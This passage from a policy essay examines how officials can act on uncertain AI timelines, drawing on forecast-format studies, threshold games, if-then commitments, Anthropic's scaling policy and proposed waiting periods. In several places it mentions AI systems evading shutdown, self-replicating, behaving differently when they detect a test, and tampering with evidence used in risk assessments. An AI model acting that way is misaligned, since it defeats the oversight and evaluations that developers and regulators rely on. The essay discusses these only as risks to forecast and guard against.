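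Many intelligence officials still avoid stating probabilities as numbers, partly because they fear that a percentage will make a guess look scientific and encourage leaders to take risks. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested that fear on 407 national security professionals, most of them senior US military officers, and on a larger online sample. Participants read about a proposed action, such as a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and others that there was a 65% chance. They then rated support for acting and for waiting to gather more information.

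Numbers did not make anyone keener to act. Whether they made officials more cautious depends on the sample:

| Sample | People | Scenarios | Change in support for acting when numbers replaced words (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, main sample | 208 | Hostage rescue, drone strike, aid to local forces | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Officials, second sample | 199 | One version of the hostage rescue | −0.81 |
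| Online | 1,458 | Hostage rescue, drone strike, aid to local forces | −0.45 |

The officials differed less than the table suggests. Numbers also lowered support, by 0.92 points, among those in the main sample who read the same version of the hostage rescue as the second sample. Numbers may therefore make officials more cautious about some decisions but not others. In the second sample, numbers also raised support for waiting for more information, from 3.14 to 4.11.

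This result is a problem for anyone who hopes better forecasts will speed up AI policy. In the hostage scenario, acting meant using force, so waiting looked like the careful choice. An official who reads that there is a 28% chance of advanced AI by 2029 might likewise ask for another study. But the official could instead see regulation as the cautious option and leaving companies alone as the gamble, and so decide to regulate. The experiment can't show which would happen, and it compared numbers with words, not ranges with single figures.

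Friedman and colleagues found that people who estimated probabilities in percentages were more overconfident than those who used words, and that the effect was strongest among the people who were worst at the task. This effect may be easy to reduce. Friedman (2025) reports in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in research involving 1,894 national security officials.

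The closest thing to a test of how policymakers respond to ranges in AI forecasts is a study of climate forecasts, conducted at the 2015 climate summit in Paris. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries, over half of them climate negotiators. Each policymaker gave probabilities for how much the world would warm by 2100, then saw what climate models predicted and could revise those probabilities.

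The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own prior beliefs. They revised those beliefs more when they saw the individual models' estimates as well as the overall range. European business students started from similar beliefs but ended up closer to the models' forecasts, and the format made no difference for them. So the best format for students may not be the best one for policymakers.

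Policymakers may also overlook how wide a range is. Vivalt and Coville (2023, *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to give policymakers, practitioners and researchers the results of studies on development programmes. Participants changed their minds more in response to good news than bad and were relatively insensitive to confidence intervals. If officials treat AI forecasts the same way, those given a median and an 80% interval will probably remember mainly the median.

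### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Even if governments or companies agree that AI is dangerous, they might fail to cooperate because nobody knows how far they can safely go.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this problem with 400 students at a German university, who played in groups of ten for real money. Each player could put up to 20 poker chips into a shared pot. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each, and every chip in the pot earned each of the ten players €0.05. A group had to contribute at least 150 chips to avert a catastrophe that would cost every player €15. An equal share was 15 chips per player, which cost €6. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

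Ten groups played with those rules, and eight of them averted the catastrophe. Another ten knew only that the loss would fall between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded. When groups knew the size of the loss but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, they contributed 77 chips on average, about half as many as when they knew the threshold. Nine of these ten groups were certain to fail, and the other cut its chance of catastrophe only to 93%. The results were much the same when both the loss and the threshold were uncertain.

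The players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than the others, then contributed less. More than four in five gave fewer chips than they had pledged.

The incentives explain why. Suppose everyone knows the threshold is 150 and the other nine players will contribute 135 chips. The tenth player's 15 chips decide the outcome, so it is worth spending €6 on them to avoid losing €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to the player who buys it, €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the return. It is worth €2 to the group, so the group would do best to buy all 200, but each player does better by leaving the others to pay.

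An uncertain loss doesn't create this problem. If it averages €15, a player whose chips decide the outcome still has good reason to contribute.

The same arithmetic shows how much the uncertainty would have to shrink. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Buying it makes sense only if €15 divided by the width of the range is at least €0.95, which means a range of no more than 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges, all centred on 150:

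| Threshold, in chips | Width of range | Groups certain to avert catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. No group escaped in the 140–160 version, although narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 led more people to keep their promises.

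A warning partway through might still help. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Some groups knew that they had to contribute $120 in total. For the others, the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. After five rounds, some of those groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

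The wider warning made no significant difference. The narrower one raised contributions in the second half of the game to about the level of groups that had known the threshold from the start. Seven of the ten groups given the narrower warning contributed at least $120, compared with three of the ten that received no warning, but with so few groups the difference could be due to chance. Only two of the seven contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed safety, although this would have cost each player only $22.

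These games are about how much effort is enough, not when a danger will arrive. The closest equivalent in AI is the level of capability at which companies would lose control of their models. If nobody knows that level, executives at each company can reason that one more model will probably be safe and that stopping alone would achieve little. Uncertainty about the date needn't have this effect, since people can agree on what to do before a danger arrives without knowing the year.

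The stakes in the games are another reason not to rely on them too heavily. The players were mostly students risking small sums, and none of them could get rich by contributing less, whereas an AI company might by staying in the race, which would make cooperation over AI harder. But the 15.8-chip cut-off depends on the size of the loss. By the same formula, a loss of €95 would make even the 100–200 range narrow enough for cooperation to be in each player's interest. People who believed that an AI catastrophe would be vastly worse than the cost of preventing it might therefore cooperate despite a lot of uncertainty, although Barrett and Dannenberg didn't test losses that large.

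The problem applies mainly to treaties and voluntary pacts. A government regulating its own companies can fine those that break the rules, so it doesn't have to rely on their pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend similar enforcement between countries, and point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that didn't join.

The games suggest that if countries postpone an international agreement until scientists know more, slightly better knowledge may not be enough. Barrett and Dannenberg also warn that early warnings may come when few options are left. More encouragingly, the games also suggest that countries may not need to agree on how bad an AI disaster would be, as long as they agree that it would be worth avoiding.

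### Events and forecasts

An event can convince people of a danger when a forecast has not. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026 (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard of. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both groups.

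This is weak evidence. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, including an argument that AI makes people dumber. It was also looking for messages that would build support for regulation. The July version relied on statements by company leaders, so the comparison doesn't show how people would have responded to a forecast with dates and probabilities.

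The July groups supported all six policies that Engagious described, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Like Menon and Zhang's results, this suggests that people's views on AI policy don't depend much on what they expect to happen.

### Presenting a range to someone with a deadline

Officials who overlook the width of a forecast's interval are unlikely to work out what it implies for a particular law. Whoever presents the forecast should therefore give them the probability that advanced AI arrives before the relevant deadline.

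Suppose a licensing law takes two years to come into force. If a legislature passes it in January 2027, it takes effect in January 2029. If the legislature waits four years, it takes effect in January 2033. The forecast Kokotajlo gave earlier in 2026 can be put to legislators like this:

| When AI matches top experts | Probability | What it means for the law |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | Too early for the law, even if they pass it now |
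| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | In time only if they pass it now |
| After January 2033, or never | 37% | In time either way |

The 35% figure matters most for deciding whether to wait, and nobody could guess it from the median and the interval. The table is also fair to people who favour waiting, since it shows a 65% chance that a four-year delay would make no difference to whether the law was in force on time. Officials may be less likely to assume that waiting is the cautious choice, because the table shows what could go wrong under each option.

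A single forecaster isn't enough, and averaging several would hide how much they disagree. The negotiators in Paris paid more attention when they saw individual estimates beside the range, so it makes sense to list each forecaster's probability for the same period. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts would have a much lower figure in the middle row than Kokotajlo, since their answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Each forecaster's definition should appear next to the number, because the experts were predicting a more demanding milestone than Kokotajlo was.

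The briefing should still include the median and the interval, after the probabilities. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people trusted a range more when it came with a central estimate, and Howe and colleagues found that giving both ends of the range helped. The presenter should also say how likely the true date is to fall outside the interval, even if this makes the forecast less persuasive.

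Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) argue in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts should separate how likely an event is from how good the evidence is. An analyst could report a 35% chance and add that confidence in the estimate is low because it depends heavily on a guess about how long a task AI must handle before it can replace a software engineer. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that precise probabilities make guesswork look like measurement. It also shows officials which research would be most worth funding while they decide.

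All of this advice comes from research on other subjects, but it would be inexpensive to test with AI forecasts. A government could show half of a group of officials a forecast as a median and an interval, show the other half the same forecast as probabilities before and after a deadline, and ask both how likely a proposed law is to arrive too late. It could also ask whether they would pass the law now, since officials might understand the forecast and still prefer to wait.

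## Conditional forecasts and commitments triggered by events

Officials can also plan around an event without specifying a date. A conditional forecast estimates what might follow the event, for example that if AI becomes able to do the work of a leading research team, there will be a 20% chance of catastrophe within ten years. A conditional commitment has the same condition but, unlike the forecast, specifies what someone will do, for example that a company will stop using such a model until its security improves. Either can fail, since the forecast can be wrong and the company can break its promise.

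### What conditional forecasts can settle

The expert panel's median of 2050 is a conditional forecast, because panelists gave it assuming that most of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute has also used conditional forecasts to look for early evidence about AI risk, with a method it calls conditional trees. Researchers ask experts which near-term events would most change their minds about a distant outcome, then arrange those events in a branching diagram with a probability on each branch.

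Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and a 20% chance that an AI will evade shutdown outside a test by 2030. The forecaster would raise the 5% to 13% if an AI did evade shutdown by then, and lower it to 3% if none did. Weighted by their probabilities, these two figures must average to the original estimate (0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%), which is a useful check on whether the forecaster has thought it through. The shutdown question is worth asking because the answer would change the extinction estimate substantially. If the answer would change it by no more than 0.1 percentage points, it wouldn't be worth waiting for.

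For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and drew up 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their view of extinction risk. The questions due to be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

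Better questions may still not bring people much closer to agreement. Another of the institute's projects, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 22 people in two groups. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. One of the best near-term questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

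These were small groups, and nobody can score a forecast for 2100 any time soon. But the result is discouraging for a government that hopes near-term evidence will settle the argument about catastrophe. A conditional forecast also doesn't show that the event causes the danger. If AIs evade shutdown because of poor training methods, a ban on shutdown tests would hide the evasion without improving the methods.

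Commitments triggered by an event are easier to agree on because people don't first have to agree on whether the event will happen. A sceptic who thinks it never will can accept the commitment because they expect it to require almost nothing of them, while a worried person can accept it because they expect it to matter a great deal.

### How a commitment removes the date

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments triggered by an AI model's capabilities. If a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay releasing or developing the model if those protections aren't ready. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six future capabilities that might deserve this kind of preparation.

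Writing a complete commitment takes five decisions:

1. Name a capability, such as helping people with a basic science education make a biological weapon.
2. Choose a test for it. Evaluators might compare how well novices plan the work with and without the model.
3. Set a warning level below the dangerous one, so that there is time to respond.
4. Fix the response, such as filters on the model's answers and better protection against theft.
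5. Decide who must carry it out, and who checks that they have.

None of these decisions requires predicting the year. The developer needs the protections when the capability arrives, whether that is in 2027 or 2045.

Timing matters again in the third step, because the warning level has to be low enough for the response to be ready before the danger arrives. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's current safety framework, shows how much this depends on the speed of progress. Early versions used a sixfold buffer, measured in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. As an illustration, the current version describes normal progress as ninefold growth in effective compute a year and doubled progress as 81-fold growth. Models would cross a sixfold buffer in about ten months at the normal rate (log 6 / log 9 =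 0.82 years) and about five months at the doubled rate. A protection that took eight months to build would therefore be ready in time at the normal rate but three months late at the doubled one.

The commitment replaces a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive with a forecast of how fast AI will improve near the threshold. The rate of improvement is easier to measure, but still uncertain. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature for anyone to say how big the buffer should be.

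Commitments triggered by events have worked at least once. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because its tests couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Anthropic had already specified the capability that would require a response and what the response would be, so nobody had to predict when a model would develop that capability.

### A threshold nobody can read

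Automated research is much harder to test for. Under Anthropic's policy, its models reach the threshold for automated research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also reach it if AI capabilities are improving at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, AI is plausibly responsible for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

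In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and included the caveat that the true figure might plausibly be above 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

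METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls an early warning threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it already had. She works at METR but didn't take part in its investigation.

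Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own estimate of about 2 had a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. An estimate this imprecise can't show whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of 2. It would have been much easier to tell whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of 1.5. If the uncertainty is about as wide in percentage terms on either side of the estimate, there is an 80–90% chance that the true figure is above 1.5, but only an even chance that it is above 2. Anthropic accepts that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

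Instead, Anthropic reworded the existing threshold in April and again in July 2026, explaining that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version clarifies that the threshold doesn't apply if AI is greatly speeding up research but overall progress is steady because other things are slowing it down. The clarification is reasonable, but a company that rewrites a threshold as it approaches it will look as though it is raising the threshold, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

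In 2025, Anthropic brought in safeguards when the evidence on biological weapons was unclear, but when it had similar doubts about automated research, it officially treated the threshold as uncrossed. This mattered less in practice because one consequence of crossing the threshold would have been an outside review, and Anthropic had already agreed to an assessment by METR. Still, the rule for unclear evidence can matter more than the numerical threshold.

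Sometimes nobody notices that a model has crossed the threshold. For example, a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test may never set off the trigger. Anthropic warns of a worse case, in which AI does much of the research behind the risk assessment and could tamper with the evidence.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people have already ignored triggers they would once have accepted. Someone writing a commitment in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close to doing them, and development has continued. The post recommends acting as though those promises had been made.

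That assumes people in 2020 would have chosen well. Anthropic's original policy had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive independently, much like the event in the Forecasting Research Institute's question. In 2024 Anthropic downgraded the threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, because it had decided that this capability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't require stronger safeguards. Anthropic may have been right, but a developer could make the same change just because it was no longer willing to keep its commitment, which is a good reason to let someone else approve such changes.

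### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that contains no unconditional promise to pause.

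Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

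Developers do have little reason to hold back alone, as did players in Barrett and Dannenberg's games who didn't know where the danger started. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made its promise in 2023. A commitment to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping is hard, as it will be in a competitive race.

Giving his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, said he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. That is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means the original promise was weaker than many people thought.

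Anthropic's current policy retains some conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match their precautions. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, the situation most likely to end badly. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

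Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that promises to stop later are generally hard to believe. A company that slows down now makes a visible sacrifice, which shows that it is serious and makes it easier for others to join. Westover also compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may be weaker than expected.

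### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes turning some of this into law. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and obeying the law wouldn't protect a company from being sued, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

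The most novel part, a speed limit, would require a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent a loop in which each AI builds its successor without human involvement.

This trigger is better designed than the one for automated research, because officials would have to show only that a model is much stronger than the last, not that it is dangerous. They would still need to define "significantly". annawang (2026) had worked through a similar idea earlier that month in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A waiting period would begin when the developer filed a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, and until it ended the developer could use the model only for safety testing. The auditor could allow early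 use in an emergency, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. A developer that wrongly said its model was exempt would face a penalty.

Many of the objections are that the wait is too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how much time it would gain. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) does the same for a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

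| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of one model starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
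| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The waits add up because they apply to each new model, but researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or use its model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. If they are roughly right, the proposal falls well short of what Amodei hoped for in September, when he wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

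Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) linked the difference between 14 and 60 days to investor pressure. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says he thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 km/h. Lifland is more generous and sees value in practising the technique.

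Other critics object to who is proposing the limits. Responding to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The November proposal partly addresses this objection by giving the power to government, but it still got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

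Lifland disagrees with Amodei more deeply about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, which would require an international agreement because America's lead over China is far shorter. A wait of a few months at the right moment might be enough if Amodei is right, but even a longer domestic wait wouldn't be enough if Lifland is right.

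A cap on computing power avoids arguments over whether a trigger has gone off because it starts on a set date, but people with different forecasts would disagree about that date. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 would want the cap in January 2027, while someone who expects AGI in 2050 would see that cap as slowing research for two decades with little benefit. The second person would give up much less under a waiting period, because it applies only when a company builds a much stronger model.

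### When a trigger is a delay

"We will act when the evidence is clear" is a conditional commitment that doesn't specify what evidence would be enough or what action would follow, and nobody is obliged to carry it out. People who want to delay AI policy can say it whether or not they mean it, and it sounds more responsible than refusing to act.

The best guide to whether a trigger will speed anything up is what people do before it goes off. Suppose models take ten months to get from the warning level to the dangerous one. If a legislature starts work at the warning on a law that takes two years to pass and bring into force, the law will be 14 months late. If the law has already passed and a regulator needs only three months to activate it, it will take effect seven months before models reach the dangerous level. This preparation costs money even if the trigger never goes off, so people who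 plan to do nothing have little reason to pay for it. It also keeps the option value of waiting, because nobody has to bear the full cost of the rule until the warning comes.

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) makes a similar argument about slowing AI down. Leicht expects governments to try it at some point, perhaps after an accident. If nobody has worked out the mechanisms by then, he expects policymakers to adopt a flawed one.

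It also matters who can change the terms. Under SB 53, large developers can rewrite the safety frameworks they have to follow. A legislature could fix the thresholds itself, or require a regulator's approval before a company weakens one. It could also set a deadline for evaluators to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and have the protections apply if they can't agree. Legislators can choose that deadline without predicting how AI will develop.

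*Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic urged AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. By the end of November, Amodei thought models might soon be able to do this. Anthropic had by then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted its 14-day wait, but the 60 to 90 days he recommended for the whole industry was still a proposal.

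## Scenarios and policies that hold up across them

A government can also prepare for advanced AI without settling on a forecast. It can draw up several scenarios, which are coherent accounts of how events might unfold. Planners use scenarios to test their plans without claiming that any of them is the most likely outcome. The government can then look for a robust policy, meaning one that does acceptably well across all the futures that people consider plausible.

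A law justified by a forecast is easy to attack. Opponents can argue for waiting by casting doubt on the forecast, without discussing the law, even if the law would be sensible no matter when advanced AI arrives. If lawmakers have checked that the law would work whether that happens in 2028 or 2050, they can concede that nobody knows the year and still pass it.

### Testing a plan against many futures

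In 1982, as a British task force sailed to the Falkland Islands, some researchers at RAND challenged their combat-modelling colleagues to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what insight was worth from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. Robert Lempert and others at RAND later developed an answer called robust decision making, which uses models to find out what would make a plan fail. A model can help with that even if nobody knows which of its assumptions will prove true.

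Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call the usual approach "predict-then-act". Analysts agree on a best estimate of the future and then choose the best policy for it, so people who disagree about the estimate can argue over it indefinitely. Robust decision making starts with a proposed policy instead:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
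2. A computer model runs the policy hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions.
3. Analysts search the results for the combination of assumptions that separates the failures from the successes.
4. Everyone looks for changes that would prevent those failures, tests the new version and decides whether the improvement is worth the cost.

RAND tested a southern California water agency's 25-year plan, written in 2005 without considering climate change, against 200 cases. The plan failed in 120 of them, meaning that its cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% higher than the agency had expected. The failures came from three conditions occurring together: at least 10% less rain, less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

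The agency didn't have to decide how likely that combination was. RAND tested a version of the plan in which the agency took the same first steps but compared supply with demand every five years and corrected any large gap. Failures fell to about 30, and some extra early spending on recycling and storage reduced them to 25. Nearly all the improvement came from the commitment to regular checks and corrections. According to Lempert and colleagues, even customers who doubted climate change could support the resulting plan.

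The method can also expose an assumption that nobody meant to rely on. In 2007 Congress debated whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against huge terrorist attacks, and eventually renewed it. Two government agencies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to the owners of uninsured buildings destroyed in an attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of them, including almost any other assumption about what Congress would pay.

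RAND developed the method and chose these examples, so they don't show how often it works poorly. The method still requires some judgment about probabilities, because somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Counting failures also treats every case as equally important. The water plan failed in 120 of 200 cases, but that doesn't mean it had a 60% chance of failing.

A further difficulty with AI is that nobody can model its effects on society as well as a hydrologist can model a river basin. People who apply the idea to AI mostly test policies against a few written scenarios or act the scenarios out. RAND's Rich Girven describes 52 two-hour exercises in which policymakers and others worked through one of nine AGI crises, such as a cyberattack or AI agents out of control. The aim was to find out which powers and plans officials would wish they had.

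### What happened to the climate scenarios

Climate research has relied on shared scenarios for decades. The IPCC's 2013–14 assessment used four paths for greenhouse gases, each named after the extra heating it would cause by 2100, from 2.6 to 8.5 watts per square metre. Because modellers used the same four paths, researchers could compare a study of harvests in India with one of floods in Rotterdam. A city could also test a sea wall against a low path and a high one without guessing which the world would follow.

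Nobody attached official probabilities to the four emissions paths, partly because emissions depend on what governments decide. Forecasting emissions would have meant forecasting the decisions that the scenarios were supposed to inform. AI timelines also depend on policy decisions, which is why several of the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 apply only if nobody deliberately slows development.

But leaving out probabilities led many readers to supply their own, as the climate scientist Stephen Schneider had warned in 2001 about an earlier set of IPCC scenarios. Scientists, officials and journalists often called RCP8.5, the highest of the four later paths, "business as usual", as though it described what would happen if governments did nothing new.

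Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. It would require the world to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century. They expected existing policies to lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the scenario the same year, pointing out that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of it and arguing that it was still the best match until mid-century.

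A path can match the record for fifteen years and still diverge from it later, so the match is little reason to keep the label for 2100. RCP8.5 remains useful for testing whether a dam or a sea wall would survive very severe warming, which could also result from lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected. But if a study presents its RCP8.5 results as the expected future, critics can easily dismiss them and may dismiss sound research as well.

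### Three sets of AI scenarios

The OECD published its AI scenarios in February 2026. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four broad possibilities:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take a person hours, though not reliably | Give detailed instructions and check the work |
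| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days | Define the tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that might take a month | Set the overall direction and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | Collaborate where necessary |

They assign no probabilities and conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four scenarios. The nine experts they interviewed expected something like the middle two, but all considered a wide range plausible.

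The scenarios also differ in more than timing. In one variant AI is excellent at computer work but poor at controlling robots, and in another it can't retain what it learns. A retraining scheme that moves office workers into manual jobs might succeed in the first variant but fail if robots improve too. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* goes further, with five scenarios that differ in how fast AI improves, how widely people adopt it and how much countries cooperate.

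Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, and part of their range of scenarios is already out of date. In "Progress stalls", AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in October 2025. Progress could still stall, but only at a higher level of capability. A government that keeps using a set of scenarios has to update them, or it will spend time preparing for futures that can no longer happen.

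*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI could take over AI research during 2027, with one ending in which developers race ahead and another in which they slow down. Ord describes it as an illustrative scenario that many journalists reported as a sharp prediction. When it came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

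Journalists were only partly to blame for the confusion. The authors put the year in the title, called the story their "best guess" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They didn't add a note explaining the difference between the most likely year and the median until November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true as written. If a story has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%.

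The detail did allow the authors to check their work. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the events of 2027 would take place between late 2027 and mid 2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would make it later still unless AI sped up the research. Their estimates then moved in the other direction:

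| When | What the authors said | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with medians somewhat later | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Around January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder: late 2029 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Progress at about 65% of the story's pace | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder: mid 2028 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
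| August 2026 | Progress at about 70–90% of the story's pace | Lifland and colleagues |
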